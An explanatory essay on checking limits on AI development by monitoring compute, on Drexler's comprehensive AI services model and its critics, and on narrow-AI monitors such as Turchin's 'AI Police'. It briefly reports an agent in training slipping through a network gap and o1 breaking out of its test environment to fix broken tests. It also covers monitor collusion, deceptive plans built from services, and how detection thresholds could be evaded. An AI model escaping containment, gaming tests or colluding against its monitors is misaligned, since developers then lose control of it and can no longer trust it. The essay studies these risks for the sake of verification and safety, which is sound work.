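# Verifying Limits on AI Development by Monitoring Computing Power with Narrow AI, and Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services

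## What would a verifier need to know, and why look at computing power?

Compute verification is a proposed way for outsiders to check whether an AI developer is keeping to an agreed limit, by monitoring the chips it uses to build its systems. Some proposals use narrow AI for part of the monitoring. A narrow AI is a system built for one bounded task, in this case recognising kinds of computation. Researchers have developed compute verification mainly for treaties between states that distrust each other, though a national regulator could use many of the same tools. The engineer Eric Drexler expects general AI to arrive as a growing set of bounded services. The narrow AI monitors would be services of this kind, and a world with many such services might be easier or harder to monitor than one with a few giant models.

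In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. The pause also covered running those models with tools, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). It followed an incident on 20 September in which an AI agent in training sent a question to an external chatbot through a gap in the network's defences, according to the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞 in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). ChatGPT and the public programming interface kept running as usual, the Beijing newspaper 北京商报 reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), so some of the company's chips were still in use.

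To confirm this stop while it lasted, a rival laboratory or a foreign government would have needed to know where OpenAI's chips were, including rented ones, and which were in use. It would have been harder to tell permitted work from forbidden work on the same kinds of machine, because a chip does much the same thing when a model answers a customer's question as when an unreleased model is being tested. The verifier would also have needed a list of the models that counted as "most capable", which only OpenAI could supply.

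Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, dated the decision to Friday 25 September, hours after the company disclosed other incidents, but OpenAI later gave the 20th as the start of the pause. Both dates can be right if work stopped before the announcement, but an outsider cannot tell from the public reports alone whether it did. The bodies that oversee such decisions, an internal advisory group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, both belong to OpenAI.

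This hardly matters for a voluntary pause of eleven days, but it matters a great deal once one party's restraint depends on another's. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had talked to his staff earlier that month about a voluntary pause coordinated with rival laboratories, and adds that agreement might be hard to reach. President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it leads China and means to stay ahead. Vice President Vance had earlier asked whether China would pause if America did, as Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) quote him in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, conclude more generally that states may refuse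 to limit themselves unless they can check on each other.

### Compute, training and inference

Compute means the computing work that chips do, or their capacity to do it. The work is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. The size of a job, in total FLOP, is easy to confuse with the speed of a machine, which is measured in FLOP per second. Most large AI models run on GPUs (graphics processing units), which are processors that do many of these operations at once.

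An AI model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters. Training changes these numbers. The developer gives the model data or tasks, measures how badly it does, adjusts the parameters, and repeats the process. Inference means running a finished model to get outputs, such as a reply in a chat, and it doesn't change the parameters. A verifier would like to be able to tell the two apart from outside, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) points out that both consist of basic arithmetic. Some kinds of training also include a lot of inference, because the model has to produce attempts before they can be scored. Programs called workload classifiers are designed to distinguish training from inference despite these similarities.

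### Watching, checking and stopping

Monitoring means observing what the chips do. In verification, an outside party (the verifier) uses those observations and any other evidence it can get to judge whether the party running the chips (the operator) has kept a rule. Scher and Thiergart describe verification mechanisms as processes or tools that raise one party's confidence that another is following the rules, usually by detecting violations. Enforcement means stopping a violation or penalising the violator.

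In OpenAI's September incident, the company's monitoring system noticed the agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to look into it three minutes later, but the run went on for two and a half hours, according to 日本時事新聞. OpenAI has since built a control system that cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. This gives a foreign government little assurance, since OpenAI both issues the order and confirms the result.

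The three sometimes overlap. A device that reports on a chip might also be able to switch it off, and Baker and colleagues want several parties to approve any such action first. They also note that a verifier may never see the violation itself, because an operator with something to hide may refuse an inspection. An agreement can treat that refusal as a breach, much as nuclear inspectors presume the worst of a state that stops cooperating.

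### What the verifier has to establish

Take a rule that forbids training any model with more than a set amount of compute, the training threshold. The operator supplies a declaration, its own statement of what its chips are doing. The verifier then has to test these claims:

- No training run exceeds the threshold. The declaration may list a run at half the permitted size, and the verifier has to find out whether the run really was that size and really produced the model that the operator shows.
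- The known data centres do no undeclared training. An honest account of one half of a building is worth little if the other half is doing something else.
- There is no undeclared data centre, and no scattered collection of chips that could do the work of one.

Baker and colleagues use much the same division but add that a verifier may also have to confirm the results of safety tests, because many rules would concern what a model can do. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, start from the chips instead. Every chip that could contribute to a violation must come under control, which means watching the chips already in monitored buildings, following new ones out of the factory, and finding hidden ones. They expect, with good reason, that the search for hidden chips will break down first as the threshold falls, because the other tasks deal with chips the verifier already knows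 about.

### Why chips are easier to watch than code or ideas

Someone who knows a training method can take it out of a laboratory from memory, and anyone with access to code or a finished model can copy the files without removing the originals. A verifier could settle many questions directly by reading a developer's code, but the developer and its government would regard that code as among their most sensitive secrets.

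Chips are physical objects that have to be made, shipped and installed, and an inspector can count them. They also come from very few places. Koopmanschap and Barten list the bottlenecks: the Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch firm ASML alone builds the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Scher and Thiergart estimate that fewer than 20 plants fabricate cutting-edge AI chips. A verifier with access to those plants could track each new chip from the time it is made.

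Chips already in the world are harder to account for. The research group Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips and traced 15.7 million of them to an owning company, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch attributed 1.12 million to China; the rest belong to a mix of smaller firms and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work would trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for. The count is impressive for one based on public sources, but a million is still a large number of chips to leave untracked.

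A verifier can detect large sites by their electricity use. Ten thousand Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, draw about 10 megawatts (MW) around the clock, and removing the heat takes cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a building of modest size. The cooling equipment for a thousand H100s resembles a hospital's or a supermarket's, and a hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container.

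The comparison with nuclear material, common in this literature, holds only in part. Cankaya and colleagues observe that chips are far more dual-use than fissile material. The same GPU can train a forbidden model or run a customer-service chatbot. Scher and Thiergart add that a stolen chip is hard to find, since little distinguishes it from any other computer at a distance. A verifier therefore has to learn what the chips are doing as well as count them. The crudest solution is to switch them off, since a chip that draws no power is not training anything, but few operators would accept that for long because the chips earn money and run services that people rely on.

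### A threshold, translated into chips

The best-known compute threshold in American policy came from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order required companies to report any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP to the federal government, but it did not ban such models. Similar thresholds are still in use elsewhere. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's duties under the European Union's AI Act, depends on "specific legal compute thresholds".

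A training run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 100 days on 29,000 H100 GPUs. An H100 can perform about 10^15 FLOP per second at the number formats common in training, but no run sustains that speed, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. At an assumed 40% utilisation, each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. A single chip would therefore need 2.5 × 10^11 seconds, or about 2.9 million days, to finish the run.

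Koopmanschap and Barten found that proposed treaties set ceilings ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The same arithmetic shows how much the work of checking compliance differs between those proposals. The last column uses their figure that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 MW.

| Threshold (FLOP) | GPU-days | GPUs needed for a 100-day run | Approximate power draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 29,000 | 290 | 0.3 MW |
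| 10^25 | 290,000 | 2,900 | 3 MW |
| 10^26 | 2.9 million | 29,000 | 29 MW |
| 10^27 | 29 million | 290,000 | 290 MW |

A training run at the old American threshold of 10^26 FLOP would occupy a conspicuous building, while one at the strictest proposed ceiling would fit in a few shipping containers. An operator could also take longer than 100 days. Spread over a year, 10^26 FLOP needs only about 7,900 GPUs and 8 MW, which is below the 10 MW at which satellite detection starts to become unreliable. A million hidden chips of this speed, if anyone could gather and connect them, would reach the same threshold in three days. All of these numbers shift as better methods get more capability out of each operation.

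The table also shows how much of a site's chip time a verifier can leave unexplained. A site with 50,000 GPUs has 5 million GPU-days available in 100 days. To rule out a 10^26 run there, the verifier must account for 2.1 million of them, or 42%, which leaves too few for such a run. With a ceiling of 10^25 it must account for 94%, and with 10^24 for more than 99%. This assumes that the site works alone. If an operator can pool unexplained GPU-days from several sites, the verifier has to add them together.

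OpenAI's pause would have been a different sort of promise, because the company could have broken it with a run far below the threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Reaching that threshold between 20 September and 1 October would have taken some 263,000 such GPUs. A verifier equipped to detect runs above the threshold might therefore have missed a violation.

### Missed violations and false alarms

Any monitor makes two kinds of mistake, and a single "accuracy" figure does not distinguish them. The detection rate is the share of real violations that the monitor flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of permitted work that it wrongly flags. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a small real example, a program by Joshua Clymer that identifies data centres in satellite images. Its detection rate was 100% for sites above 10 MW and zero for smaller sites, but the sample included only four of the smaller ones.

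Suppose a verifier screens 10,000 jobs, of which 10 are disguised training, meaning training altered to look like permitted work. A monitor with a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1% would flag 9 of the 10 violations, but also about 100 of the 9,990 permitted jobs, so only about one flag in twelve would be correct. Each false flag may lead to an inspector asking to see confidential code, or to an unfounded diplomatic complaint. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the monitor would raise about 10 false flags alongside the 9 correct ones, and the verifier could plausibly follow up on all of them.

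Large training runs last for months, which gives the verifier many chances to detect a violation. If each day's check is independent, a monitor with only a 5% chance of catching a violation each day has a more than 99% chance of catching it at least once in 100 days. The checks may well not be independent, since a disguise that works one day will probably work the next. Repeated checks also produce more false alarms. With a 1% chance of a false alarm each day, and again assuming independence, an innocent site has a 63% chance of being falsely accused at least once in 100 days.

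Random checks of an operator's records follow similar arithmetic. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and the verifier examines *k* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Cankaya and colleagues give the example of 3,200 checks, which have a 96% chance of finding a false record if one in a thousand is false, however many records there are in total. The formula assumes that checkers recognise every false record they examine. If they recognise only half, the chance falls to 80%.

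## What is Drexler's comprehensive AI services model?

A compute threshold works best if dangerous AI comes from a few very large training runs. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) described a different route, comprehensive AI services (CAIS), in which a collection of task-focused services becomes generally capable without any single system needing all the abilities.

Drexler, who made his name in nanotechnology, wrote the report at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and shared it in parts between 2016 and 2018. He was largely responding to a scenario then common among AI safety researchers. The mathematician I. J. Good had suggested in 1966 that a machine better than people at designing machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at the same institute, explored the dangers in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In the usual version, the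 explosion happens inside one AI system that has its own goals, acts in the world and keeps rewriting itself. Drexler calls such a system an AGI (artificial general intelligence) agent. He thinks an AGI agent is possible and dangerous, but unnecessary.

### Bounded services

Drexler uses "service" to mean a task that a system performs for a client, who may be a person or another program. Services typically deliver "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, turned that phrase into a definition in his 2019 summary, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*. A translation service receives a document, spends a limited amount of computing on it, returns the translation and stops. A system whose goal is to make a company as rich as possible has no such stopping point. Bostrom expected such systems to gather resources and protect themselves because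 more money, chips and time would always help them, whereas a service with an hour to finish a job has little reason to do either.

Each service in Drexler's model is bounded, but one of them is the service of developing new services. Suppose a hospital wants a program that plans its operating theatres. Some systems would interpret the request and ask for clarification, others would propose designs, build them and test them, and others would monitor the finished program and upgrade it. No single system can do everything, but the collection eventually can, because it can make whatever service it lacks. Drexler intends "comprehensive" in CAIS to mean much the same as "general" in AGI.

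Alexander (2019), in *Book Review*, compares this with the history of machines. A human body can run, lift and fight, but engineers built the car, the crane and the gun separately, and each does its job better than a body does. On this view, a superhuman service for running presidential campaigns couldn't design a rocket, just as Photoshop can't run a spreadsheet.

Drexler also distinguishes between learning and competence, two things people tend to confuse. If a drug stopped a brilliant engineer from forming long-term memories, she would still be a brilliant engineer. Software developers routinely train a system, freeze it and release a copy that can do its job without learning anything more. The copy doesn't need to contain any machinery for building AI, either. Separating development from application lets developers pool the experience of a fleet of self-driving cars and send every car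 the same upgrade. It also lets them test a product at length, knowing that it won't have changed by the time customers use it.

Drexler's model includes agents, such as self-driving cars, which pursue goals and act in the world. He expects AI development services to produce many stable, task-focused agents as one kind of product. The development process itself doesn't need an agent at its centre, especially not one that rewrites itself.

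### The translation example

Drexler's main example of a safe but potentially superhuman service is language translation. Translating well requires knowing a great deal about the world. A superhuman translator would draw on psychology, history, chemistry and engineering, but its job would still be to turn one piece of text into another.

Drexler could point to real systems, such as a single Google model trained to translate between 12 language pairs. It used no more parameters (278 million) than a model for one pair, and it came reasonably close to the best single-pair models. Inside the model, sentences with the same meaning produced similar patterns of numbers whatever language they came from. The model had apparently learned something about meaning, though its only task was still translation.

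The training data, the scoring and the limits on computation kept these systems on task without anyone having to define translation formally. Drexler argues that stronger optimisation tightens these limits, because a developer who rewards both quality and efficiency penalises any computation used for something else.

The translation example shows that a system can have very broad knowledge and still do one bounded task. But translation is a favorable case, because it takes seconds, a bilingual reader can check it, and the system never has to carry out a plan. Drexler leaves open how many other tasks are like this. He also warns that the same breadth of understanding, applied to "unconstrained profit maximization by autonomous corporations", could create enormous risks.

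### The argument, premise by premise

The case for expecting services before AGI agents is spread over several sections of the report. Put in order, it runs as follows:

1. AI improves through research and development, which consists of many loosely connected tasks, such as devising training methods, building benchmarks, searching for better network designs and designing chips. None of them requires a system that can do everything.
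2. If advances in AI allow the automation of all human tasks, they allow the automation of these, because AI research is a human task too.
3. As AI takes over more of the research, progress speeds up, and the improved tools speed up the next round. The improvement is spread over many systems, and no system has to modify itself.
4. An AI that could improve itself would have to be good at AI development before it became good at seizing power. Its developers could use that skill to speed up ordinary research first.
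5. People value AI for the services it provides. A collection of services that can develop new ones can provide anything that an AGI agent could.
6. There is therefore no compelling practical reason to build an AGI agent, and superhuman services will come before one, or easily could.

Drexler's premises about research are hard to fault. His examples from 2017 were modest, such as programs that searched for better network designs within limits set by people, and he expected fundamental ideas to depend on human insight for some time. But he also expected automation to become nearly complete eventually. Alexander misses this in his otherwise clear review, which describes human researchers as still putting the pieces together.

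Drexler also makes a good case that one self-improving system wouldn't necessarily be simpler than a whole industry of separate tools. Such a system would have to do everything that AI research does, and putting all that work inside one system doesn't make it any simpler.

The premise about value is the weak one. It is true partly by definition, because if a service is anything an AI does for a client, and the collection can produce any service, an agent has nothing to add. Drexler more or less accepts this. He writes that anyone who thinks an AGI agent could offer more has either misunderstood the model or rejected it, perhaps as unfeasible. But the definition doesn't establish whether the services would be as fast, cheap or convenient as an agent, and buyers care about all three.

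### A forecast and a piece of advice

Drexler forecasts that AI development, which already produced services in 2019, will continue to do so up to and beyond human level. He also recommends deliberately staying on that path and writing guidelines that encourage it, because with many separate systems, developers can have some criticize what others propose and can compare independent answers. He thinks it fortunate that the development he expects is also the one he recommends, since developers will adopt safety measures more readily if the measures don't slow them down.

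If companies rush to build open-ended agents, Drexler's forecast will be wrong, but his advice against building them may become more urgent.

*How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a guide by a long-time reader, is more generous and describes Drexler as mainly helping people see what they could build. That may fit his recent essays, but in 2019 he wanted the model to have "substantial and arguably predominant weight" in questions of AI safety and strategy, so it seems fair to test it as a forecast.

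### What Drexler concedes

Drexler acknowledges that AI services can be dangerous. He writes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe AGI agents. Anyone with superhuman services for AI development could use them to build such an agent, and he expects someone to succeed "unless actively prevented" because so many people dream of doing it. He adds that services could help criminals and hostile governments, or produce media as addictive as a drug. Services might also interact to produce unintended agent-like behaviour, a problem he leaves for further study.

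Drexler's hope depends on superhuman AI services arriving before a dangerous agent does. People can then use those services to prepare, for instance with AI security systems that detect and contain such an agent.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who commented under Shah's summary, doubted that anyone would get time to prepare. He asked why somebody wouldn't build an agent out of the services as soon as they existed. Shah suggested that Drexler would see little to gain from it, because the agent would be hardly more capable than the services. Dai replied that Drexler would then have had no need to write a whole section on defending against such agents. The best explanation Dai could find for the expected delay was Drexler's remark that AGI agents, unlike services, require conceptual breakthroughs.

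Dai also suspected that the most important safety services would arrive late. For example, judging how disruptive a new technology will be seems to require broad reasoning about situations with few precedents, and an AI capable of that could already have produced a lot of risky technology. These worries are serious because the model concedes that someone will probably build a dangerous agent, and it is much less reassuring if there is no time to prepare for one.

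### Would people settle for services?

An older debate concerned "tool AI", which provides information and leaves the acting to people, as a map program does when it suggests a route. The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that agents will beat tools in the market because people are slow. If human approval takes up a fraction *h* of the time a process needs, speeding up everything else can make the whole process at most 1/*h* times as fast. Better software can at most double the speed of a trading system that spends half its reaction time waiting for a person. In chess, teams of a human and a computer once played better than computers alone, but Gwern reports that from around 2007 the humans' mistakes increasingly decided the teams' games.

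He also expects agents to be more intelligent, because a system that can choose what data to learn from, how long to compute and which tools to use should learn better than one that can't. When acting doesn't help, an agent can choose not to act, so with enough experience it should never do worse than a tool.

Part of this criticism doesn't apply to Drexler's model, because its services are allowed to act. Drexler also accepts that competition will lead people to leave fast, tactical decisions to AI. He doesn't extend this to strategic decisions, where he thinks quality matters more than speed. A system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and senior people will probably want to keep their authority.

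The AI researcher Richard Ngo is less confident. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), he imagines a company where one AI gives advice, another carries it out, and the chief executive can no longer improve on either. The company then has no reason to keep the executive, and the combined system may end up with an unbounded goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this is dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats, but they disagree about how strong competitive pressure will be. Alexander finds much of the report convincing but still expects pressure to build agents eventually, and says he doesn't understand why Drexler disagrees.

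### Putting an agent together from services

Ngo also points out that someone or something has to combine the services. A service that could do this for any task would need a broad understanding of the world and might have to supervise complicated plans for a very long time. If it had goals of its own, it could use all the other services to pursue them.

In Dai's simpler version, someone connects a service that makes plans to one that carries them out, and connects both to the internet. Each part can satisfy the definition of a service. The planner might take an hour, stay within its budget and return a plan that takes ten years to carry out. Its bounds apply to writing the plan and don't limit what happens when someone follows it. A plan to cure cancer could involve human extinction and deceiving anyone likely to object. A person who read it would presumably reject it, but Dai imagines someone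 in a hurry who strips out the human-readable version and sends the plan straight to machines.

Drexler replies that a system of competing parts doesn't have to behave like one agent with one goal, even if each part is perfectly rational. Economists and game theorists study such systems because the whole can behave differently from its members. Another commenter, Peter McCluskey, thought Drexler would reject "cure cancer" as too broad a task for software and would have people divide it into narrower ones. Shah added that nobody has trained the whole system towards a long-term goal, and that people can inspect the plans that pass between its parts. He admitted that this "does not clearly solve any major problem".

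These answers would satisfy someone who was building a system of services and wanted it to stay under control, but Dai was asking about people who don't much care whether it does. In their case, the model depends on responsible organisations getting powerful services well before anyone else, which McCluskey considered one of the weakest parts of Drexler's analysis.

### One general model or many special ones?

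Shah's main disagreement with the report came from the recent history of machine learning. Researchers in computer vision and language had repeatedly found that end-to-end training, in which one network learns a task from raw input to final output, beats a system of separately designed stages. Shah expected services to come first because structured systems need less computing power, but he expected a single general agent to do better than services at most tasks once developers could train one.

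Ngo doubted that difficult tasks divide neatly. To write his comments, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise it as he went and draw on wide background knowledge, and he couldn't see how several services would share that work. He also thought many services would need the same basic abilities, so merging them might be more efficient. He argued that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into anything that can compete with a unified agent.

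In an email reply to Shah, Drexler attributed the belief that an integrated agent must be more flexible or efficient to an "illusion of simplicity" that arises because the agent's inner workings are out of sight. The report also argues that end-to-end training produces competence at a particular task, and that general ability consists of a great many tasks. After the exchange, Shah still thought that opaque, integrated systems would gradually replace modular ones. He was less sure that he and Drexler disagreed about whether the integrated systems would have long-term goals, since an opaque, integrated system can still do only bounded work.

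A commenter on Shah's post suggested a middle way, in which text classifiers, keyboard correction and machine translation could all use one shared language model, and their errors could be used to improve it. This suggestion was closer to what happened than the picture most readers took from Drexler's report.

### How the forecast has fared

The report came out about a month before OpenAI's first paper on GPT-2, an early large language model. Drexler had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services. Developers instead trained a few very large models on broad collections of text, then adapted the same model to translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions.

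Drexler reviewed the report in 2023 and thought its abstract picture had held up well. Companies were using general models for focused jobs, and researchers were using models to help train other models, for example by generating training data. But he had become less confident in some of the claims his argument needs most. Language models had combined a wide range of abilities in one system, which significantly weakened his case that AGI agents must be more complex than services, though he didn't consider this decisive. General agentic systems also looked easier to build than he had thought, and he now expected people to build them, though he still saw no good argument for doing so. He also didn't find it reassuring that a model able to imitate many kinds of people could just as readily play a dangerous agent.

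By then he had also proposed the open agency model, a version of the idea that suited language models better. For a large project such as building a factory, people give the goal and budget to several generative models, which produce a variety of plans. Other models compare and criticise the plans, and most are discarded. Task-focused agents then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, with schedules and budgets, while separate monitors check the results and prompt revisions. Drexler stresses that these are divisions between roles, and that large, arbitrarily capable models could fill any or all of them.

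This answers much of what Shah and Ngo said about general training, because the planner can now be as broad and integrated as anyone likes. But Drexler can no longer argue, as he could in 2019, that a component would lack abilities far from its own task, the way a vision system can't prove theorems. With general models in every role, safety depends much more on the critics being independent of the planners, and two copies of the same model are likely to miss the same problems.

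The same issue came up in a debate under *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a 2023 post by the researcher Matthew Barnett on how general models had changed the outlook for AI services. One commenter argued that AI was heading towards a single unified entity, since every copy of ChatGPT had the same memories and largely the same values, and the field now consisted of three big laboratories with three big models. The reply was that GPT-4, the model then behind ChatGPT, was still a bounded service, and that its copies didn't conspire to pursue long-term goals. Another participant wanted models from different companies to check each other's work in short sessions with no lasting memory. That would restore some of the independence Drexler had relied on, provided the companies hadn't trained their models on much the same material.

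In late 2026 laboratories sell general models as agents that often work in teams. Drexler sees his own model in this, and writes in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* that AI systems with many components have become dominant and that coordinating them has become central. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which sells such agents, credits Drexler in *My agents are working. Are yours?* (2026) with realising, before ChatGPT, that people would first encounter powerful AI as a set of interacting services rather than as an inscrutable independent agent.

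They have a point. An agent that takes on a programming job, works for a day within a budget and returns the result is a service by Drexler's definition. A team with planners, workers and reviewers looks much like an open agency.

The claim that AGI agents offer no compelling value has held up less well. Today's products aren't the self-rewriting systems that Drexler had in mind, but companies clearly see value in making general models more agentic. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says they do this because it makes business sense and users want it. Bounded assignments also haven't reliably kept systems within the limits their developers intended, and a system doesn't need long-term aims of its own to exceed those limits. The supplement describes how OpenAI's o1 model broke out of its test environment to fix some broken tests.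 The agent behind OpenAI's September pause also got past the limits on its network access.

Whether the forecast was right depends on what counts as a "service". Ngo complained in 2019 that Drexler had replaced a fuzzy notion of AGI with a fuzzy notion of service. The forecast could hardly have failed if a general agent sold by monthly subscription counts as a service, but it has mostly failed for language-based work if Drexler meant separate systems with separate competences. His account of how AI improves has proved more accurate, with models assisting a research process spread over many people and tools.

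Drexler said less about who would own the services. The 2019 report treats automated research as compatible with either strong or weak centralisation. The guide to his work lists, among the subjects he says little about, the trend towards very big models that only a few companies can afford.

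## Why give the monitoring to narrow AI?

Proposals for using AI to guard against AI are older than Drexler's report, and not all of them relied on narrow AI. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) proposed a general AI, somewhat smarter than people, that would hold back dangerous technology for up to 200 years.

### Goertzel's AI Nanny

Goertzel wanted time to prepare for the "Singularity", his name for the upheaval he expected once machines became far more intelligent than people. His argument has five premises:

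1. Nobody can realistically halt the advance of technology.
2. As it advances, small groups can do more damage with less skill and money.
3. People will become less and less able to monitor technology worldwide and head off disasters.
4. An AI Nanny is much easier to build than an AI that would reliably bring about a good Singularity.
5. A permanent or very long ban on new technology would be undesirable.

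The third premise is the one that matters for verification, because it gives a reason to have machines do the monitoring. But the Nanny would do much more than monitor. Goertzel imagined it as far above people in intelligence as people are above apes, connected to surveillance systems worldwide and in control of a huge force of robots. Its goals would include preventing any technology that threatened its work, and it would be strongly inhibited from changing those goals or rapidly increasing its own intelligence.

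Critics asked how the Nanny would recognise a new technology smarter than itself. Goertzel answered by comparing the Nanny to an intelligent person supervising the projects of a room full of chimps. This comparison explains why he wanted a general system, since the supervisor has to understand whatever the others come up with. He admitted that the plan needed something like a world government, or one party acting without permission. He replied only "Oops" to the worry that somebody might discover a fatal flaw after the Nanny was running.

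Muehlhauser and Salamon, who wrote about the intelligence explosion, objected that making the Nanny safe would mean solving almost all the safety problems of a self-improving AI. Goertzel thought it far easier to build a system that doesn't change its goals than one that preserves them while rewriting itself. His claim seems plausible, but stable goals don't help much if the designers got them wrong, and the Nanny would control too much for anyone to correct it easily.

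### Turchin's narrow version

Alexey Turchin, who studies risks to human survival, starts from this criticism in *Narrow AI Nanny*, where he argues that a superintelligent guardian brings back the control problem it was supposed to solve. He looks instead for a system without general intelligence that gets its power from large amounts of data and other resources. One of his precedents is the machine Alan Turing designed to break the German Enigma cipher. It only generated and tested guesses about a code, but this gave the Allies a great advantage in information.

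Turchin calls the monitoring part of his proposal "AI Police". It would have instruments in every research centre capable of dangerous AI work, and would look for early signs of trouble and identify people or companies doing banned research. He models it on software from the data-analysis company Palantir, which New Orleans used to identify potential criminals from their social network activity. Turchin's system would therefore mostly watch people, which is much more intrusive and open-ended than watching chips.

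In Turchin's alarming route to such a system, the intelligence service of a nuclear superpower uses narrow AI to gain a decisive advantage, and the superpower takes over the world and then sets up the AI Police. He writes that this is "not what we recommend" and that he would much prefer a United Nations committee, yet he concludes that the narrow approach may be "our only chance" of preventing a hostile superintelligence. But the monitoring doesn't depend on a takeover. Turchin says that even a peacefully created committee would need AI Police, and states could use similar tools under an agreement, without anyone ruling the world.

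In a later paper, *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019) described four levels of AI Nanny. The lowest is a distributed surveillance system with little intelligence that enforces a ban on self-improving AI. The next three, in ascending order, are a large data-driven AI built by an international project, a network of narrow AIs acting as police, and Goertzel's superintelligent guardian. They suggest that a system weaker than Goertzel's might be clever enough to control research while people could still control it.

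Compute monitoring belongs near the bottom of this scale. The same paper lists scarce resources that a global authority could restrict, including supercomputers, electricity and the world's roughly 200 chip factories of all kinds. Measuring the use of a scarce machine takes far less understanding than predicting what a researcher will do next.

### How far Drexler's text goes

Turchin and colleagues also apply Drexler's model by suggesting that his AI services could supply the surveillance needed to stop rogue AI. The closest Drexler's report comes to this is Section 32, which covers physical security in general and does not describe how to meter chips or distinguish training from inference.

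The section describes how people could use superhuman services to prepare for superintelligent agents with hostile goals. AI systems would first compete to design attacks and defences, using simulations biased in the attackers' favour. People would then deploy well-resourced security services, which would carry out "physically-oriented surveillance" and act to forestall threats. The surveillance would collect enough information to set reliable upper bounds on the physical harm that untrusted actors could do.

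Setting an upper bound on what a group can do is easier than reading its intentions. Someone who knows that a group has no fissile material can rule out a nuclear bomb without learning what the group wants. The same reasoning applies to chips. If an operator's unexplained chips could perform at most 10^25 FLOP before the next inspection, the verifier can rule out a run of 10^26 FLOP in that time. This step follows naturally from Drexler's approach, though he doesn't make it himself. He says that crude security measures might need tight limits on actors' physical resources, while better ones could interfere less.

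Drexler calls this "only an abstract sketch". He leaves aside what would lead powerful governments to agree on it, a large omission for anyone hoping to base a treaty on the section.

Other parts of the report discuss monitoring more directly, but mainly as a way for people to manage their own AI systems. In section 9, Drexler observes that developers can limit a system by restricting the information and resources that reach it. They could also monitor which services it uses. A system that organises food production has good reason to use cooking and delivery services, but a request for help making neurotoxins should trigger a warning. Section 14 lists monitoring among the services that could help people manage dangerous agents, and in section 23 Drexler proposes using AI of comparable ability to check an agent's plans and actions. He adds in section 29 that security systems could have far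 greater resources than their opponents, including for gathering intelligence.

Drexler comes closest to discussing compute monitoring in section 24, on automated AI research. He says that people could watch information flows, "resource allocation" and the capabilities of new components, and intervene if something looks unsafe. He puts the details of that monitoring outside the scope of his discussion.

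AI monitors might also collude with the systems they are supposed to watch. Drexler argues in section 20 that such collusion is fragile. He says it becomes harder when there are many systems with different histories and objectives, especially if a single defector can expose the rest. It is also harder when each system makes one decision without a memory of earlier ones and can't observe most of what the others do. He is discussing superhuman systems that answer questions, which are bounded in their tasks but extremely capable. Turchin wants the monitor to be limited in ability. A small workload classifier is narrow in both task and ability, and it has no means of colluding with other systems.

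### What narrow monitors do well

The simplest reason to use narrow AI is the amount of data. If 50,000 chips each report ten readings a second, a site produces 43 billion readings a day. Fixed rules can handle some of this, such as by flagging every group of chips that runs at high power for a week. But climate simulations and molecular and financial modelling also run at high power for a long time, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that power readings alone can't distinguish them from AI training. It suggests applying machine learning to several signals together. One possible signal is the share of a chip's instructions that multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total, which is most of the work in a neural network.

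A basic classifier combines such signals in a weighted sum. If a job's readings are *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, its score is *s* = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …, which the classifier converts into an estimated probability that the job is training, *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)). The developer uses jobs of known type to adjust the weights *w* and the constant *b* until *p* is high for training and low for everything else. The verifier then chooses a cut-off, perhaps flagging every job with *p* above 0.8. A lower cut-off catches more violations but raises more false alarms.

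Speed is a weaker argument for using narrow AI than it might seem. In a 100-day run, a monitor that takes a day to produce a result uses only 1% of the time available. Fast detection matters more if the verifier can stop a run, or if the rule forbids even short ones.

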